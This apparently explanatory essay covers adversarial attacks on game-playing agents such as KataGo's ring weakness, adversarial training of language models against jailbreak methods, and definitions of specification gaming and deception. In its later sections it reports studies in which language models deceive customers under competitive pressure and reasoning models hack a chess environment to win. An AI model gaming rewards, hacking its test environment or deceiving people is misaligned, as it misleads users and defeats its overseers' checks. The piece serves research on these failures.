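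That was premature, as a later OpenAI blog post, *More on Dota 2*, lists three kinds of exploit that succeeded. In one, the player drew dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell. In another, the player used two items to move faster than the bot at the start of the game. The third mostly took skill, because the player had to land several difficult attacks in quick succession. More training had presumably dealt with the tricks OpenAI's testers knew about, but new players used others.

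### Superhuman Go programs

Even a very strong player can have gaps like those of OpenAI's clumsy humanoids. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, which learns by self-play and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

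The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Yet the adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it, and KataGo beats amateurs and professionals alike, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. This also poses a problem for a 2020 argument by Wojciech Czarnecki and others that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

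People can use the trick too. One author, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that after several months of this training, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94 per cent of games even without searching ahead. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the retrained KataGo with search switched on.

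Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked newer KataGo networks that had more of the same practice, and a fresh adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42 per cent of games against it at the same level of search. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and still beat it 78 per cent of the time with a ring attack.

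Changing the network hadn't removed the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues name self-play itself as a likely cause. They suggest that an opponent "identical in strength and reasoning process" may discourage exploration. If neither copy of a program knows how to attack a ring, neither loses games by building one, so playing an equal opponent with the same blind spot doesn't correct the mistake. The evidence is indirect because Tseng and colleagues didn't train a comparable program without self-play. They also allow that the fault could lie with deep learning more generally.

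### Wider pools and more training

The researchers who developed these attacks also give the best reasons to think they can be resisted. Gleave and colleagues proposed a continually growing population of opponents. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any *fixed* attack took little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. If attacks took less computing power to find, a defender could train against far more of them. More search also helped. One new adversary beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4096. But the 42 per cent attack still worked against much deeper search than that, so search alone doesn't stop every attack.

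Training against a wider pool of opponents seems to help without solving the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies from single-player training with policies from two methods that use many opponents. In league training, a population of agents play each other, while policy-space response oracles (PSRO) repeatedly adds a new policy trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. The policies from these two methods were generally harder to exploit, but a dedicated attacker eventually won more than half its games against each of them. In an evenly balanced game, no attacker could expect to win more than half its games against a Nash equilibrium policy.

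More training doesn't always repair a weakness either. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the legal moves available to self-play agents in small poker games and other settings, and the agents didn't recover with extended training. This is a harsher test than Gleave's, because an ordinary opponent can't remove legal moves.

One result with language models is more encouraging. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) simultaneously trained one model to write prompts that draw out harmful answers and another to resist them. It then tested the defender against established attack methods that adapt to their target. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0 per cent against the original model to 7.2 per cent against the defender, and TAP's fell from 48.8 to 10.0 per cent. Both methods write readable prompts, the kind of attack the training was mainly meant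 to stop. GCG, which tends to produce gibberish, still succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time, down from 61.6 per cent.

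## Emergence, specification gaming and deception: what the results are examples of

One humanoid ducks under an arm, another stays in the middle of the ring and a third wins lying down. At least four labels could apply to these odd behaviours, and the labels are easy to confuse.

*Emergent behaviour*, in the 2017 paper's sense, is behaviour that no reward term directly specifies and that arises from the interaction of learning agents. In research on large language models, "emergent abilities" are abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. A model shows "emergent misalignment" when fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it behave harmfully in areas the examples didn't cover.

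Whether a behaviour is *surprising* depends on the observer, but whether a reward term rewarded it directly does not. A wrestling coach might have predicted the head-butts, and nobody finds them surprising the second time.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define *specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their example is a student who copies somebody else's homework to get a good mark. To apply this label, one has to know both what the designer wanted and what the designer wrote down. *Deception* involves misleading somebody, and definitions differ on whether it has to be intentional.

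### Sorting the 2017 behaviours

Ducking is emergent because it helps the runner only against a blocker that has learned to raise an arm. It isn't gaming, because it gets the runner across the line, which is what the designers wanted. Head-butting is also emergent, though slightly less clearly, since it would presumably topple even an opponent that had learned nothing. It isn't gaming either, though it may look like a foul, because the designers asked for a wrestler that knocks the other one down.

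The wrestlers that stood in the middle of the ring are the paper's clearest case of specification gaming. Because Bansal and colleagues never phased out the exploration reward for these agents, standing still could earn more than fighting an equal opponent. The goalkeepers that learned to stay upright instead of defending are another case. Neither behaviour is emergent, because the exploration reward directly reinforces it.

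The result counts as specification gaming even though the researchers left the reward on deliberately, to see what it did, and had already designed annealing to remove it. Those choices make the result less of an accident, but the definition requires only that the agent does well on the written objective while missing its purpose.

Carrying the ball to the goal is harder to classify. It collects the exploration reward for staying near the ball, which looks like gaming, but a kicker that walks the ball past the keeper still scores. Its main fault is that a competent keeper stops it easily. It seems to be partly gaming and partly just a bad strategy.

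The designers evidently added the keeper's two bonuses because they wanted realistic-looking play as well as saved shots, and the plain win-or-lose reward hadn't expressed that. The paper doesn't describe how keepers behaved without the bonuses. If they saved shots by collapsing in the ball's path, one could call that gaming, but only relative to a preference that the designers hadn't yet written into the reward.

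The adversarial blocker that Gleave and colleagues trained wins while lying on the ground. The 2017 reward would have given it 0 for that, so they must be counting any match in which the runner fails to arrive as a win for the blocker. Under that simpler rule, the blocker wins in a way the game's designers never intended. This is better described as exploiting a weak opponent than as gaming the study's objective, which was to find any behaviour that beats the runner. It also isn't emergent in the strict sense, because only one of the two agents was learning.

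### Is the feint deception?

The kicker's quick movement left and right is the behaviour that most invites the word "deception". Whether the word fits depends on the definition.

On a *behavioural* definition, an agent deceives another if its behaviour causes the other to act as though something false were true and the deceiver benefits, whether or not it intended to deceive. To show that the kicker deceives in this sense, one would need to show that keepers go the wrong way more often after its sideways movement, and that it scores more as a result. One could adapt Gleave's blinding experiment to test this, by hiding the movement from the keeper and checking whether the keeper saves more shots.

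A stricter definition also requires intent or belief, meaning that the deceiver must know the truth, expect the other to be misled and act for that reason. PPO can produce a feint without any of this. If matches that happened to include a swerve ended in goals more often, training would make the swerve more likely, whether or not the network predicted anything about the keeper. Researchers might find evidence of the stricter kind if they could read from the kicker's internal memory where the keeper was about to go and show that the swerve depended on that prediction. Such a prediction may be possible, since the kicker observes the keeper's joints, but Bansal and colleagues list "reasoning about other agents" among the skills that future work might add.

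The paper supplies neither kind of evidence. The kicker could be feinting, but it could also be lining up the shot or recovering its balance. The wrestler's sidestep at the edge of the ring is an even weaker example of deception, because dodging a charge works even if the charging agent hasn't been misled.

Researchers can test a language model's knowledge by asking it questions, which they can't do with a kicker. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a test with 112 customer-service cases. The test scores a false statement as a lie only after checking that the model can correctly state what the customer is entitled to, so that ignorance isn't counted as dishonesty.

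Even if proven, a feint by the kicker would not be specification gaming, because fooling the goalkeeper is part of football and the kicker's designers wanted it to score. Deception and specification gaming overlap when an agent misleads whoever gives the reward. In a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and others, a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that a human evaluator thought it had grasped the object. This was specification gaming and, on the behavioural definition, also deception.

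### Hide-and-seek and its exploits

A later OpenAI experiment has much better examples of specification gaming. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek, again with PPO and self-play. Igor Mordatch worked on both papers.

The agents are simple spheres, so they don't have to learn to walk. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. They can grab objects, move them and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Hiders get +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, while seekers get the opposite. For the first 96 of the 240 steps, no one gets a reward and the seekers can't move, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents get −10 for straying too far outside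 the play area, and there is no reward term for boxes or ramps.

| Phase | What the agents learn | Total episodes by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase; hiders run away | Early training |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls to make a shelter | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
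| Box surfing | Seekers use a locked ramp to get on top of a box, then ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

This is a longer chain of moves and counter-moves than anything in the 2017 paper, and the evidence for it is stronger. Baker and colleagues averaged results over three training runs and tracked how many boxes and ramps the agents moved and locked, so the changes in strategy can be measured as well as seen on video.

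The study also bears on the idea that complex behaviour can come from a simple world. Agents competed in every version of the arena, but fewer phases of behaviour emerged in the simpler ones. All six phases appeared when the arena had randomly placed walls, four appeared without walls, and only two appeared when each side also had just one agent. The skills carried over only modestly to other tasks. Agents with hide-and-seek training did slightly better than both comparison groups on three of five tests.

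Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last phase. Box surfing works because of a quirk in the simulation, in which an agent can push itself along whether or not it is touching the ground. If it grabs the box it is standing on and pushes, the box comes too. The researchers also found three other exploits:

- **Endless running.** Before the penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it for good.
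- **Ramp removal.** Hiders abused the simulator's handling of contact to get ramps out of the play area altogether.
- **Ramp launching.** Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and shot into the air.

Endless running fits the definition of specification gaming best. The reward function scored hiders on staying out of sight and didn't require them to stay in the play area. The other three behaviours exploit faults in the physics more than in the reward, since a surfing seeker does find the hiders. People who collect such cases usually count both kinds as specification gaming, on the reasonable ground that a designer who writes a simulator also specifies what the agent may do.

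Box surfing is therefore both emergent and an exploit. Baker and colleagues present it as the fifth phase of their main result, but also list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid. Hide-and-seek became the standard multi-agent example of specification gaming because people know how the game should go, the odd behaviour is easy to spot, and the researchers described it as exploiting flaws in the environment. OpenAI's announcement gave the exploits their own section, titled "Surprising behaviors".

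A surprising behaviour may or may not be specification gaming, depending on what the designers intended. In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets around an arena and rewarded hiders for keeping seekers away from the food, hoping the hiders would build a large fort over it. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation period and boxed them in. The researchers called this "completely surprising" and were pleased with it. The hiders gamed the objective if the intended outcome was a large fort, but not if it was protected food, which they achieved more thoroughly than a fort would have.

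### How later work uses the 2017 paper

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, maintains a public list of specification-gaming cases. A copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has about 60 entries. It includes hide-and-seek, with all four exploits, but not the 2017 competition paper. The entries run from the 1980s to 2021, so the paper's age doesn't explain its absence. Three entries concern Karl Sims's evolved creatures, including some that were bred for speed and achieved it by growing tall and falling over.

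The omission seems right for the behaviours that made the paper known, such as ducking and head-butting. The wrestlers that stood in the middle of the ring arguably do belong on the list, since it includes similar cases, such as a robot footballer that earned reward for touching the ball and so vibrated against it as fast as possible, and a simulated cyclist that circled its destination because its reward didn't penalise riding away. But Bansal and colleagues mention the passive wrestlers in only a few lines, as evidence for annealing. They cite no work on AI safety, whereas Baker and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda for the field, when they discuss the exploits.

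Three later papers use the 2017 work, but none treats it as an example of specification gaming or deception. Baker and colleagues cite it alongside Sims as an earlier demonstration of complex behaviour in a simple physical world. Gleave and colleagues attacked its trained agents, which is the work's most direct use in safety research. *DiffFP* cites it as work that did not test exploitability.

### Does competition make language models misbehave?

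A feint in a simulated penalty kick is harmless. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked for a more serious effect, in which pressure to win makes AI systems less honest with customers or voters.

The best known is El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the results for misconduct. The models were instructed to stay truthful throughout.

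These are the percentages of messages with each problem, before training and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
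| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Most of the rates rose, but the abstract makes the effect sound larger than it is. Its most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. Qwen's sales misrepresentation rose by roughly four pitches out of 1024.

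Some of the headline pairs also combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. In the detailed results, the sales gain comes from Llama under the simpler training method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. The 14.0 per cent rise comes from Llama under text feedback. The elections figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

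The results also depended a good deal on the audience. In the original experiment, which used short biographies to describe the simulated people, misconduct rose in 18 of 20 combinations of model, method and problem. When El and Zou repeated it with people described only by traits such as age and income, misconduct rose in 13 and fell in 7. On average, populism and sales misrepresentation rose with both audiences, but with the second, election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

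El and Zou tested one trained model on real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the persuasion carries over to humans. This result doesn't show whether people would also have rewarded the false claims, and El and Zou allow that real users might penalise fabrication.

The study isn't a test of self-play either, because the model's rival in training was another draft of its own and no opponent improved over time. There was also no control group that learned to please an audience without having to beat an alternative. The experiment shows that training for approval can increase misconduct. This is close to ordinary specification gaming, because the written objective was the audience's choice, while the intended outcome was a persuasive message that was also true. The paper's subtitle uses the term "emergent misalignment", but the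 researchers looked for harm in the same tasks the models were trained on, not in unrelated ones. They also didn't check what the models knew, so an invented detail, such as a silicone watch case where the product description mentions no silicone, could be a guess rather than a lie.

Later work suggests that models can deceive without competitive training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models bid against each other for work, and most of them deceived by default, before any learning from the contest. Telling GPT-5 that deception was allowed made its bids more deceptive, from 0.64 to 0.78 on the study's measure, but didn't help it win. In bidding over several turns, one group of strong models won less often when told they could deceive (66 per cent) than when the instructions didn't mention deception (80 per cent).

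Other studies point to the incentive itself. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception in bargaining agents and warns of the risk of training agents to maximise financial gain. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) says studies repeatedly find that marketplace agents behave worse once honesty and payoff diverge, and proposes changing what the marketplace rewards. The customer-service test found large differences between the 18 models it covered, so the incentive isn't the only factor. Fine-tuning for honesty reduced lying under the same incentive. Fine-tuning that rewarded deception didn't make models lie more often under the incentive, but it made their lies more successful in conversations where they had no incentive to lie.

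Language models in contests also find exploits like those in hide-and-seek. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), researchers told models to win against a chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the test environment without any prompting, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work. A strong opponent probably makes hacking more likely, since honest play was unlikely to win. But models also exploit tasks that don't involve an opponent. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built a varied set of tasks in which unintended actions could earn a high score. Every model they tested took such actions at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least.
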